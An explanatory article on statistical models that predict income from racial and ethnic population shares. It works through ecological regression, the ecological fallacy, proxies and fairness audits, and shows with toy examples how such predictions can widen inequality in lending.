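# Racial and Ethnic Population Shares as Predictors of Income: Proxies, Fairness and Whether to Exclude or Audit

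## What does it mean to predict income from racial population shares?

Some statistical models estimate the income of a place, or of its residents, from its population shares, which are the percentages of residents in each racial or ethnic group. In the United States, the place is often a census tract, an area of roughly 4,000 people for which the Census Bureau publishes both racial composition and income. Students fit these models to learn regression, and researchers fit similar ones to study inequality between places.

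People disagree about what to do with the shares. A modeller can leave them out, keep them in for accuracy, or leave them out and use them afterwards to check how the predictions affect different groups. The choice depends largely on what the model predicts and about whom, and quite different predictions are easy to confuse.

### One row and one regression

A tract table has one row per tract. Baselight's *Acs2017 Census Tract Data*, a copy of a public table from the data-science site Kaggle, has 74,001 rows and 37 columns. Its first two rows describe tracts in the same county, Autauga County in Alabama. A few of the columns look like this:

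| | First tract | Second tract |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,845 | 2,172 |
| Hispanic | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| White | 86.3% | 41.6% |
| Black | 5.2% | 54.5% |
| Asian | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Poverty rate | 10.7% | 22.4% |
| Median household income | $67,826 | $41,287 |
| Survey error in that income | $14,560 | $3,819 |

The income figure in the bottom line comes from a sample survey, and in the first tract its error is more than a fifth of the figure. A model of tract income therefore predicts a quantity that nobody knows exactly.

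To fit a regression is to choose a weight for each input so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the incomes in the table. In symbols, for place *i* with *k* inputs:

income*ᵢ* = β₀ + β₁x*ᵢ*₁ + … + β*ₖ*x*ᵢₖ* + ε*ᵢ*

The x's are the inputs, the β's are the weights (β₀ is a starting value) and ε is the error, the difference between the actual value and the sum. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, finds the weights that minimize the total of the squared errors.

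A course text, *Chapter 4 Regression*, fits this equation to the 159 counties of Georgia. Counties are larger than tracts, but the procedure is the same. The data come from around 1990, and GWmodel's *Georgia*, a documentation page for the table, defines the six inputs as percentages of each county's population. The first county in the table works out as follows:

| Input | County's value | Weight per percentage point | Contribution |
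|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | $52,599 |
| Rural | 75.6% | +$73.77 | +$5,577 |
| Bachelor's degree | 8.2% | +$697.26 | +$5,718 |
| Aged 65 or over | 11.43% | −$788.62 | −$9,014 |
| Born outside the US | 0.64% | −$1,290.30 | −$826 |
| Below the poverty line | 19.9% | −$954.00 | −$18,985 |
| Black | 20.76% | +$33.13 | +$688 |
| **Predicted median income** | | | **$35,757** |

The county's actual median was $32,152, so the model's prediction is about $3,600 too high, which is less than the regression's typical error of around $5,200. The six inputs account for 77% of the variation in median income between the counties. That fit is less impressive than it sounds because one of the inputs, the poverty rate, is itself calculated from residents' incomes.

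The weight on percent Black is small and positive, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero because its standard error ($37) is larger than the weight itself. A companion course text, *Practical 3 Modelling with Regression and GWR*, applies the same weights to invented counties. The predicted income is $48,961 for a county that is 75% Black with 10% of residents in poverty, and $35,041 for one that is 5% Black with 20% in poverty. The racial share adds only about $2,500 to the first prediction. The weight reflects only the association between percent Black and income that remains after accounting for poverty, education and the other variables, so its small size does not mean that race and income are unrelated in Georgia.

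### An area's income or a person's

The Georgia regression uses data about a place, not about individuals, to predict that place's income. Readers can check the prediction against the place's published median income.

Predicting a particular person's income from where they live is a different task. Suppose a company knows only that a customer lives in the first Alabama tract. The natural guess for the customer's household income is the tract's median, $67,826, and the company would make the same guess for every other household there, even though half earn more and half earn less. About one in ten residents is poor, and the company would guess $67,826 for their households too. If the company's model takes racial shares as inputs, its prediction also depends on the race of the customer's neighbours. A Black family and a white family on the same street get the same prediction, which changes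 for both when the tract's racial composition changes. Inferring individuals' incomes from area averages in this way risks what statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

A model can also predict a person's income from that person's own race. Each row of the data then describes one person and records that person's race instead of the neighbourhood's racial percentages. Two people of the same race in different tracts could get the same prediction if their age, schooling and other inputs matched, and neighbours of different races could get different predictions.

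These are three separate tasks, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. A regression on tracts can predict tract income accurately but individual salaries poorly. An experiment on individual records may show that dropping a person's race reduces accuracy only slightly, but that isn't direct evidence about dropping a racial share from a model of places. The objections differ too. Someone who objects to judging people by their race has an obvious complaint against a model that takes each person's race as an input, but would need a further argument about how the output is used to object to a model that fills in a missing figure for a county.

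### Where these models occur

The data are publicly available, both in copies such as the Kaggle table and from the U.S. Census Bureau itself. The 2019 edition of the Bureau's Tract Level Planning Database combines housing, demographic and socioeconomic figures for every tract in the country, including Puerto Rico. Anyone with a laptop can regress income on racial shares in a few minutes, which helps explain why the exercise is used in teaching. The Georgia course treats percent Black as one of six columns, though its author remarks in passing that the labels have "lots of issues" and leaves those to another module.

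Researchers also model area income without racial shares. *Scalable GWR* (2019) models the median household income of 72,359 tracts from the share of adults with a degree, the share of residents who speak English at home, and average age. Its method, geographically weighted regression, lets each input's weight vary from place to place, so the share of adults with a degree can matter more in one region than in another. *Dynamic Spatial Bayesian Machine Learning Model* (2026) models the logarithm of counties' median household income from 2005 to 2024. On that scale, an error of 0.0775 means missing a county's income by about 8%.

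Inputs need not come from a census. *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup* (2017) estimated the income and racial composition of areas from the cars visible in street photographs, using census figures as the ground truth. Its race columns were White, Black and Asian, with no separate Hispanic category. Tables differ a good deal in which groups they include (the Georgia one has only percent Black), and a model can detect differences only between those groups.

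Other datasets include both racial shares and income but were designed to predict something else. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) is an older benchmark for comparing methods. It covers 1,994 American communities with 122 candidate inputs, mostly from the 1990 census, including the Black, white, Asian and Hispanic shares and median household income. The intended target is violent crime, but a user could predict income instead. Separate columns give each group's per-capita income within a community, as distinct from its share of the population. However, the compilers rescaled every column to run from 0 to 1, and they warn that this makes it meaningless to compare white and Black per-capita income in the same community. A recent tract-level example is *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026), which predicts broadband adoption from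 65 inputs, including five racial and ethnic shares, an index of racial diversity and several measures of income.

The standard research task for predicting individual income is ACSIncome, which uses records from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, trained income predictors on its records for California and Texas and passed the predictions to a procedure that divides a limited budget among people. In such a system, a wrong prediction harms somebody because the budget is spent before anyone learns the true income.

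### Why shares and income go together

Household income in the United States differs greatly by race. The Census Bureau measures these differences in two surveys, and the results for 2025 agree on the order of the groups and roughly on the size of the gaps. *Map shows household income for every state* (Marsden, 2026) gives the medians from the American Community Survey, and *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026) gives those from the smaller Current Population Survey.

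| Median household income, 2025 | American Community Survey | Current Population Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | $122,161 | $126,300 |
| White | $90,931 (non-Hispanic) | $91,930 |
| Hispanic | $76,206 | $73,260 |
| Black | $59,022 | $59,980 |
| All households | $84,780 | $87,460 |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) gives the same overall figure of $87,460. In both surveys, the median Black household has about 65% of the income of the median white household, and the median Asian household has more than twice the income of the median Black household. These gaps change over time. According to the Bureau's *Median Household Income Increased for Most Race and Hispanic Origin Groups* (2026), nearly every group's median rose in most states between 2005–2009 and 2020–2024 after inflation, but the median for non-Hispanic white households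 fell in five states. Weights fitted to an old table may therefore fit a new one badly.

Even when groups differ in income, racial shares can help predict an area's income only if the shares vary between areas. If every tract had the same racial mix as the country, the share columns would hold the same numbers in every row, and a regression could not use them to distinguish one tract from another. Residential segregation creates this variation. The two Alabama tracts are in the same county, but one is 5% Black and the other 55%. Many large cities are segregated on a bigger scale. Chicago has been among the most persistently segregated since 1990, and Detroit, Houston and Atlanta also have sharply distinct Black and white neighbourhoods. Where groups with different incomes live apart, an area's racial composition helps predict its income even if the composition itself has no effect on income.

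Government and lenders helped produce that separation, most notoriously through redlining, the practice of withholding loans and insurance from neighbourhoods with many minority residents. In 1935 a federal board asked the Home Owners' Loan Corporation to map the security of real-estate investment in 239 cities, with the safest areas in green and the riskiest in red. About 85% of the people in the red areas were white, but those areas also took in most of the country's Black urban households. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, told banks to avoid areas with "inharmonious racial groups", and between 1945 and 1959 Black Americans received less than 2% of federally insured home loans. Historians still debate how far the maps themselves guided lenders, but the lack of mortgage money made it harder for these neighbourhoods to attract and keep families who could buy homes.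 Congress banned discrimination in housing in 1968 and in credit in 1974. But in the 1980s the reporter Bill Dedman found that lending by Atlanta banks followed race rather than income, as they often lent in lower-income white neighbourhoods and passed over middle-income Black ones.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, whose use in decisions is restricted by law or by a fairness standard. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. One of the three inputs in *Scalable GWR* is the share of residents who speak English at home. The researchers chose it because they expected English to help people find business partners, but it is plausibly also a proxy for the Hispanic and Asian shares. Parked cars can also be a proxy if a model can estimate a neighbourhood's racial composition from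 them.

Exclusion, also called fairness through unawareness, means leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs. An audit measures a model's predictions or errors by group, whether or not the group is an input. The two are easily combined. For example, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) added census data, excluding race and ethnicity, to models that assess home values for property taxes. It then sorted the results by the Black share of each block group, a subdivision of a census tract. Assessed values fell on average where more than about 30% of residents were Black and tended to rise elsewhere. Accuracy improved throughout, slightly more in mostly Black neighbourhoods. These comparisons required racial data, though the models used none. Auditors who have no record of people's race must estimate it, for instance from surnames and neighbourhoods.

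The remaining two terms come from anti-discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute or a deliberate stand-in for it, as when a lender lowers an applicant's estimated income because the applicant is Black. Disparate impact means unjustified unequal results from a rule that is neutral on its face, as when a lender requires the same minimum estimated income of everyone and so turns away far more Black than white applicants without a good enough reason. Using a racial population share is hard to classify as either. The share describes the applicant's neighbours and may not reflect the applicant's own race, but it is an explicitly racial input and a convenient stand-in for a lender who wants one.

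## What does the weight on a racial share measure?

A racial share describes a place, so reading its weight as a fact about the residents requires an assumption about how incomes vary from place to place. That assumption is usually doubtful, and nobody can check it from the tract table alone. People often rely on it when they see that tract income falls as the Black share rises and conclude that Black residents earn less, with the weight showing how much less.

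### When the weight equals the gap between groups

Suppose a city has two groups, A and B. Members of A earn *a* on average, members of B earn *b*, and both averages are the same in every tract. If *s* is the share of a tract's residents who belong to B, the tract's mean income is

(1 − *s*)*a* + *sb* = *a* + (*b* − *a*)*s*

The right-hand side is a straight line. Mean income is *a* in a tract with no B residents and *b* in a tract with only B residents, so the slope is *b* − *a*. A regression of mean income on *s* therefore gives the income gap between the groups without data on individual incomes. Statisticians call this ecological regression, from an old use of "ecological" for data about areas, or Goodman regression, after Leo Goodman, who wrote about it in 1953.

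An area's mean income is always the average of its groups' means, weighted by their shares. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) call this the accounting identity in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*. (Medians don't average this way, so the algebra is only approximate for a table of median household incomes.) The rest of the derivation depends on what Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*, named the constancy assumption, which is that members of a group are the same on average wherever they live, apart from random variation. For income, this means Black residents of a wealthy suburb earn on average what Black residents of a poor inner-city tract earn. That is hard to believe, because people need more money to afford housing in some tracts than in others.

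If *a* and *b* can differ from tract to tract, 500 tracts give 1,000 unknowns but only 500 equations, because the table supplies one mean income per tract.

Exact constancy is also too strict for any real table. If it held, every tract would lie on the line and two tracts would be enough to work out both averages, as *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* points out. Researchers therefore rely on a looser version, in which a group's average may vary between tracts as long as the variation is unrelated to the tracts' racial composition. Goodman warned against assuming even this.

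### The toy city

A made-up city with two tracts of equal size shows how much depends on the assumption. Incomes are in thousands of dollars. Group B makes up 0.1 of the first tract and 0.9 of the second, and the mean incomes are 77 and 53. The slope is (53 − 77) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = −30, and the full line is 80 − 30*s*. Two very different cities fit these figures:

| | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
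| First tract, A residents | 80 | 77 |
| First tract, B residents | 50 | 77 |
| Second tract, A residents | 80 | 53 |
| Second tract, B residents | 50 | 53 |
| **Tract means** | **77 and 53** | **77 and 53** |
| **Slope** | **−30** | **−30** |
| Gap between neighbours | 30 | 0 |
| Citywide mean, A | 80 | 74.6 |
| Citywide mean, B | 50 | 55.4 |
| Citywide gap | 30 | 19.2 |

In version one, constancy holds and the slope is the true gap. In version two, everyone in a tract earns the same, whatever their group. B residents still earn less on average across the city because nine in ten of them live in the poorer tract, so their mean is 0.1 × 77 + 0.9 × 53 = 55.4. The slope of 30 overstates the citywide gap by more than half, and it overstates the gap between neighbours by the full 30, since neighbours earn the same.

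Tract means of 77 and 53 also fit other cities, such as one where B residents earn 10 more than their A neighbours in both tracts (86 against 76 in the first, 54 against 44 in the second). Adding more tracts along the same line wouldn't help, because each would add two more unknowns.

The ambiguity shrinks as segregation grows. If one tract were entirely A and the other entirely B, the tract means would be the group means, and the gap would have to be 30. If the tracts instead had B shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the same line would give mean incomes of 68 and 62. The slope would still be −30, but if both groups earned the same within each tract, the citywide gap would be only 1.2. A slope fitted to fairly mixed tracts can therefore be 25 times the gap it is meant to measure.

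The line predicts a mean income of 65 for a tract that is half B, whichever version is true. Someone who only wants to predict a tract's mean income can therefore ignore the difference between the versions, but it matters when someone uses the weight to describe people.

Los Angeles in 1980 looked more like version two. Freedman and colleagues took census figures for voting-age citizens and fitted a trend line for each group, showing how the percentage with a household income of at least $20,000 changed with the Hispanic share of the tract. The ends of those lines are as follows:

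| Household income of $20,000 or more | Hispanic citizens | Non-Hispanic citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Where the Hispanic share is near zero | 54.2% | 55.0% |
| Where the Hispanic share is near 100% | 31.8% | 26.2% |

Hispanic and non-Hispanic citizens were both poorer in the more Hispanic tracts. Within any given tract, the trend lines put the two groups within six points of each other, and in the most Hispanic tracts the non-Hispanic residents were worse off. But a tract-level line would run from about 55% at one end to about 32% at the other, and ecological regression would estimate from it a gap of about 23 points between the two groups.

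### Robinson's correlations

Social scientists have known about the problem since at least 1950, when Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 census to compare correlations across areas with correlations across individuals. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. Robinson studied illiteracy among everyone aged ten or over.

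| Correlation with illiteracy | Nine census divisions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black, or percentage Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being foreign-born, or percentage foreign-born | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

The top row is weaker evidence against constancy than it looks, because averaging can raise a correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 or more even if constancy holds. About 16% of Black people were illiterate, compared with about 3% of white people. Despite this large gap, the individual correlation is low because most people in both groups could read, so knowing someone's race revealed little about whether that person could. Averaging over a whole state removes most of this individual variation and leaves mainly the differences between places.

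Robinson gave the exact relation. If *r* is the correlation across all individuals and *r*_w the average correlation within areas, the correlation between areas is

*r*_area = (*r* − *r*_w √(1 − η*ₓ*²) √(1 − η*ᵧ*²)) ÷ (η*ₓ*η*ᵧ*)

The two η's measure how strongly race and illiteracy cluster by area, from 0 for no clustering to 1 for complete clustering. Dividing by the η's makes the result larger because both are below 1. Merging states into divisions lowers both η's, because larger areas are more mixed, and this is mainly why the figure rises from 0.773 to 0.946.

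Averaging alone cannot explain why the sign reverses in the bottom row. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with about 3% of native-born people, yet states with larger immigrant shares had less illiteracy. Immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. Constancy therefore failed for native-born people, whose literacy rate tended to be higher in states with larger immigrant shares. Some of Robinson's state data were wrong, but the correlation is still negative (−0.46) with the correct data.

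Robinson concluded that researchers could not validly substitute area correlations for individual ones. Many turned to surveys instead, but that was of little use to people studying elections, where the secret ballot hides individual choices, or to historians of periods before surveys existed.

### King's method and the neighbourhood model

King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, tried to make area data usable for such purposes. King's opening illustration is similar to the toy city. Women cast 40% of the votes in one precinct and 60% in another of equal size, and opposition to a ballot measure is also 40% and 60%. These totals are possible if all of the women and none of the men oppose the measure, as the pattern might suggest, but also if 80% of men and only 20% of women across the two precincts oppose it.

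The method partly uses simple arithmetic to set limits on a group's poverty rate. In the second Alabama tract from the previous section, 54.5% of residents are Black and 22.4% are poor. The Black poverty rate there can be at most about 41%, which would be the rate if every poor resident were Black. It could also be zero, because there are enough other residents to account for all the poverty. In the first tract, which is 5.2% Black and 10.7% poor, the Black poverty rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. These limits are certain but often too wide to be useful, and they are weaker still for mean income, which has no ceiling.

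King combined the bounds with a regression. Within each area, the known totals limit the possible pairs of rates, such as the Black and white poverty rates, to those on a line. King's model treats every area's pair as a draw from the same bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate falls below 0 or above 100%. It estimates that distribution from all the areas, then uses it to find the most likely part of each area's line. The method handles yes-or-no outcomes, so an analyst of incomes would have to estimate the percentage of people above or below a threshold.

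This avoids a common problem with ordinary ecological regression, which has produced impossible estimates such as −20% of African Americans voting. King also tested the method on cases where the true values were known, including poverty among men and women in 3,187 small areas of South Carolina. He reported accurate results but warned that no method could be precisely right every time.

Freedman and co-authors disagreed in a review, *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009). They reported that King's estimates were far from the truth in their test data and similar to those of ecological regression. A much cruder rule, which they called the neighbourhood model, did better. Under this model, neighbours behave alike whatever their group, as in version two of the toy city.

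Freedman and colleagues had developed the model for a lawsuit over the electoral districts of Los Angeles County. The plaintiffs used ecological regression to argue that Hispanic and non-Hispanic residents voted very differently. One contest was a 1982 primary for sheriff in which a Hispanic candidate named Feliciano ran. For a precinct with 50 Hispanic and 450 non-Hispanic registered voters, the fitted line predicts 42.5 votes for Feliciano. Ecological regression attributes 9.2 of those votes to Hispanic voters. The linear form of the neighbourhood model uses the same line but attributes 4.25 to them, and the election returns give no evidence for one split over the other.

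Party registration offered a test, because the true figures were available:

| Registered as Democrats | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 66.8% | 53.5% | 13.3 points |
| Ecological regression | 80.5% | 50.1% | 30.4 points |
| Neighbourhood model | 61.0% | 54.5% | 6.5 points |

Ecological regression estimated the gap at more than twice its actual size. The neighbourhood model came closer, at half the actual size, but it will understate any difference between neighbours. The authors also had a stake in the result, since they consulted for the lawyers defending the county, whose case was stronger if the groups voted alike.

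The neighbourhood model also has a logical weakness. As Kuriwaki and McCartan mention, it can generally hold at only one scale. In version two of the toy city, it is exactly right for tracts. But an analyst who had only citywide figures and treated the city as one neighbourhood would find no gap, when the true gap is 19.2.

### The 2026 reassessment

Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's model needs the same constancy assumption as Goodman's regression. King's model lets each area have its own rates, but draws them from a distribution that doesn't depend on the area's racial composition. Cutting the distribution off at 0 and 100% rules out impossible rates and often reduces the error, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when a group's average rate changes with its share of the population.

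Their example of that bias is George Wallace's segregationist campaign for president in 1968. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents, as expected, but in North Carolina he did better in them. A naive regression on North Carolina's counties would suggest that Black voters preferred Wallace, but in a survey only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for him. The likely explanation is that white voters supported him most strongly where they had many Black neighbours.

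The proposed remedy is to weaken constancy. A group's average may differ between areas, as long as it is unrelated to racial composition among areas with similar covariates, which are other measured characteristics such as education or distance from a city. The analyst multiplies each racial share by each covariate, so that each group can have its own relationship with, for example, education. The fitted model then predicts an average for group B in each area, and the analyst averages those predictions in proportion to how many B residents live there. The result is an estimate for the group as a whole, which no single weight in the regression provides.

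They tested this on about 5.1 million registered voters in North Carolina, where public files record both race and party. In those files, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. Using only precinct totals, King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. Adding covariates for education, income, age, population density and distance to a city or university reduced the error by 6 points, but most of it remained. Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the estimate for an all-Black area.

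Estimates of the income gap could easily err in the same direction. If Black residents of mostly Black tracts earn less than Black residents of other tracts, and white residents of mostly white tracts earn more than other white residents, the slope will exaggerate the gap. Covariates should reduce the exaggeration, but an analyst with only tract data cannot tell by how much.

Researchers use ecological regression to estimate how racial groups vote because ballots are secret. They don't need it to find the income gap in the United States, because the Census Bureau asks people about both their race and their income. The published medians for each group are a much better guide to the gap than the weight on a racial share.

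### Reference groups and other inputs

With more than two groups, it matters which share the modeller leaves out. Suppose groups A, B and C earn 80, 50 and 60 everywhere. A regression with a starting value and all three shares has no unique solution. The shares always sum to one, so adding 10 to the starting value and subtracting 10 from every weight leaves each prediction unchanged. Modellers usually solve this by omitting one group's share, which makes that group the reference group.

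| | Starting value | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A omitted | 80 | – | −30 | −20 |
| B omitted | 50 | +30 | – | +10 |
| No starting value | – | 80 | 50 | 60 |

All three rows make identical predictions, but C's weight is negative when the comparison is with A, who earn more than C, and positive when it is with B, who earn less. Kuriwaki and McCartan avoid this issue by dropping the starting value, which makes each weight the group's own average.

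In the Georgia regression, percent Black was the only racial column, so its weight compared Black residents with all other residents combined. Weights are easier to misread when a table lists most groups but omits small ones. The listed shares then add up to slightly less than 100%, and software will fit all of them without an error message. Each weight compares its group with the few people the table leaves out, and small changes in the data can change that weight a lot.

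The weight on the racial share can also change when the modeller adds other kinds of input. Suppose 50% of adults in the toy city's first tract have a degree, and 20% in the second. If *d* is that percentage, the formula 37 + 0.8*d* gives 77 and 53, the same values as 80 − 30*s*. So does the average of the two formulas, 58.5 − 15*s* + 0.4*d*. All three fit the data equally well, so the weight on the racial share could be −30, −15 or zero.

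In a real table with many tracts, education does not track race perfectly, so the regression can find a single set of weights. It estimates the racial share's weight using only the part of the share that the other inputs fail to predict. If a relevant input is missing, the share's weight includes some of that input's influence, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. If the other inputs predict the share almost perfectly, little variation remains and the weight becomes erratic. For the 1968 election, Kuriwaki and McCartan consider adding the percentage of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Constancy is more plausible among counties with a similar history of slavery, but that history predicts the Black share so well that the regression would be highly unstable.

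The choice of inputs also changes what the weight measures. If Black residents of a Georgia county have low incomes, the county's poverty rate will be higher, and the regression will attribute much of the income shortfall to poverty. That is probably one reason the weight on percent Black was so small.

### Why the weight is not an effect of race

A weight could match the income gap perfectly without showing what causes it. If B households replace some A households in the toy city's first tract, raising *s* from 0.1 to 0.2, the line predicts that mean income will fall from 77 to 74. In version one this prediction is correct, but only because lower earners have replaced higher earners. The residents who stayed earn the same as before.

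In version two, the outcome depends on why neighbours earn the same. If local employers pay everyone 77 whoever lives in the tract, the newcomers will earn 77 too and the mean will not change. If employers and lenders withdraw as the B share rises, everyone's income could fall to 74, including the remaining A residents'. Redlining worked roughly this way, since lenders responded to a neighbourhood's composition and everyone living there bore the consequences. The regression gives −30 in all of these cases. Someone deciding whether to encourage integration or punish lenders would need to know which case applies.

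Data on individuals would remove the confusion between places and people, but would leave a deeper difficulty in treating race as a cause. A claim that one thing causes another usually implies that the outcome would have been different if the cause had been different. That comparison is easy to imagine for a tax or a training course, but it's much less clear what it would mean for a particular person to have been of another race with everything else the same. Someone born into a different racial group would probably have had different parents, grown up in a different neighbourhood and attended a different school, and the police and employers might have treated that person differently.

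One response is to treat race as a social category made of many components and study them separately. These include ancestry, skin colour, name, dialect, neighbourhood, family wealth and how other people classify someone. Some can vary while others stay fixed. For example, an experimenter can send employers applications that are identical except for names that suggest different races. Any difference in the replies is a causal effect of the name and of what employers infer from it. Such a difference is often evidence of discrimination, but the experiment covers only one component at one stage of a person's life.

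A more radical version of the argument is that race consists of these components, so nothing is left to vary once they are held fixed. On this view, a regression that adjusts for schooling, neighbourhood and family wealth fails to isolate the effect of race, because the adjustment removes much of what being Black in the United States involves and only the remainder is labelled "race". Defenders of adjustment can reply that it suits some narrow questions. To find out whether a lender treats equally qualified applicants differently, it is right to compare applicants with the same income and credit history, even though race helped to shape both.

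Both sides can accept that the choice of variables to adjust for has to follow from a specific causal question, such as what a lender did or what a school district failed to provide. The designer of a model that predicts tract income instead picks inputs because they improve the fit, so the weight on a racial share reflects whichever components of race are not captured by the other inputs, along with the sorting of people between tracts.

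## How can such a model reproduce or widen inequality?

A lender can use a model of income without knowing why the weight on a racial group's population share is negative. The lender compares the model's income estimate for each applicant with a cut-off. This can harm people even if the model fits its data well and nobody at the lender means to discriminate.

### Giving everyone the neighbourhood average

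In version one of the toy city, A residents earn $80,000 on average and B residents earn $50,000. The fitted line predicts $77,000 for everyone in the first tract and $53,000 for everyone in the second, so a resident of the second tract who earns $90,000 gets the same prediction as a neighbour who earns $40,000.

Suppose everyone in the city earns either 90 or 40. In both tracts, four-fifths of group A and one-fifth of group B earn 90, which gives the group averages of 80 and 50. The lender wants borrowers who earn at least 60.

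| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean actual income | 80 | 50 |
| Mean predicted income | 74.6 | 55.4 |
| Approved if the lender uses actual incomes | 80% | 20% |
| Approved if the lender uses predictions | 90% | 10% |
| Earners of 90 refused because of predictions | 10% | 90% |
| Earners of 40 approved because of predictions | 90% | 10% |

The predicted income gap between the groups is 19.2, smaller than the actual gap of 30, but using the predictions widens the gap in approvals from 60 percentage points to 80. This mostly harms B's high earners, because the lender refuses the nine in ten of them who live in the second tract. The lender also refuses A's high earners who live there, but they are only a tenth of A's high earners.

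Racial shares aren't essential to this result. The education formula from the previous section, 37 + 0.8*d*, also predicts 77 and 53, so it leads to the same refusals.

The lender could avoid these mistakes by asking for payslips. Firms are more tempted to use area averages when asking is difficult or awkward, for instance when deciding whom to send an offer or what price to show a website visitor.

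### Recorded incomes that reflect discrimination

A model can predict incomes correctly and still pass on an injustice. Suppose employers in version one pay B workers 50 on average for work that would earn A workers 60. Fair pay would raise mean income from 77 to 78 in the first tract and from 53 to 62 in the second. A model fitted to actual pay predicts 53 for the second tract, which is below the lender's cut-off of 60. Everyone in that tract then loses access to credit because of the employers' discrimination, including the A residents, who are paid fairly.

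The prediction of 53 is reasonable for estimating what residents can afford to repay this year, but poor for someone who treats income as a sign of skill, such as a recruiter deciding where to advertise. Checking the predictions against recorded incomes would not reveal the problem, because both reflect the same underpayment.

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcomes that a model is trained to predict are skewed against a group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured its effect by adding it to seven research datasets. They changed favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for some members of the disadvantaged group, trained models on the altered records and tested them on unaltered ones. They also varied how many of the group's members remained in the training data and how well the other inputs served as proxies for group membership.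 Leaving members out did less damage than researchers commonly assume, while label bias combined with strong proxies could do far more.

This is a concern for tract models because a regression can use a racial share, or a close proxy for one, to identify where the underpaid people live. But the evidence is indirect, since the study's only income dataset compared men with women and married people with unmarried people, not racial groups. The altered outcomes in the study were also false, whereas an underpaid worker's recorded income is usually accurate.

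### Predictions too close to the average

Predicted incomes vary less than actual ones. If a least-squares regression accounts for a fraction *R*² of the variation in income, the predictions for people who earn *y* average about

mean income + *R*² × (*y* − mean income)

The Georgia regression from the first section accounts for 77% of the variation in income between counties, so on average it understates high incomes and overstates low ones. Its predictions average about $7,700 above the mean for counties with incomes $10,000 above it, and about $7,700 below the mean for counties $10,000 below it.

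Predictions fall much closer to the mean in a sparse model, meaning one with few inputs or little data. In the toy city, a person's tract accounts for only 23% of the variation in individual incomes, and the overall mean is 65. Predictions average 70.8 for people who earn 90 and 59.2 for people who earn 40. Adding inputs such as occupation and schooling would normally spread the predictions out and bring them closer to actual incomes.

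Statisticians sometimes pull estimates towards the mean on purpose. If a survey reached only a few households in a tract, their average income may be far from the tract's true average. A common remedy is to blend it with the average for a wider area:

estimate = *w* × tract average + (1 − *w*) × city average

The weight *w* is smaller when the survey reached fewer households. With a weight of one quarter, the estimate for the second tract is 0.25 × 53 + 0.75 × 65 = 62, and the estimate for the first is 68. Blending usually reduces the total error across many tracts by removing a lot of random noise. But if 53 and 77 were the true averages, blending has greatly understated the income gap between the poor tract and the rich one.

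### When predictions change later incomes

The lender's decisions can also change people's incomes, which we have treated as fixed so far. Credit can help people start a business or pay for training, and their later incomes become the data for the next model.

Version two of the toy city, in which everyone in a tract earns the same, gives a simple example. Each year the lender fits a new model to current incomes and lends more in the tract with the higher prediction. Suppose nine-tenths of the income gap between the tracts would last into the next year without any effect from lending. Suppose also that, through credit, each dollar of predicted gap adds *c* dollars to next year's gap. Then

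next year's gap = (0.9 + *c*) × this year's gap

The tracts start with a gap of 77 − 53 = 24.

| Effect of credit (*c*) | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| 0 | 24 | 21.6 | 19.4 | 17.5 |

The gap grows if credit adds more to it each year than would fade on its own, stays the same if the two are equal, and shrinks if credit adds less. Lending can still do harm while the gap is shrinking. With *c* at 0.05, the gap after three years is 20.6 instead of the 17.5 it would be without the effect of credit.

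In the top row, the citywide gap between A and B rises from 19.2 to 25.6 in three years, and the weight on B's share goes from −30 to about −40. In every year, the lender treats neighbours identically and the model fits the data perfectly.

Refitting the model strengthens the loop. If the lender kept using the original predictions of 77 and 53, the gap in the top row would still grow but would level off at 48. Predictions too close to the average weaken the loop. If the model predicted only half the real gap, credit would add half as much and the gap would stay at 24.

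Whether the gap widens or narrows also depends on who uses the model. If a charity used the same predictions to give more money to the poorer tract, *c* would be negative. With *c* at −0.2, the gap would fall from 24 to 8.2 in three years.

All of these values for *c* are invented. The real value would be hard to estimate, because richer areas get more credit for many reasons besides a lender's model.

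### The same error can help or hurt

A person can be denied a loan if the model underestimates their income, or denied aid if it overestimates it. In version one of the toy city, the predictions kept B's high earners from getting credit. Suppose the council uses the same predictions to offer a grant to everyone whose predicted income is below 60. Everyone in the second tract gets the grant and nobody in the first does. Among people who earn 40, the council turns away 90% of those in A and 10% of those in B.

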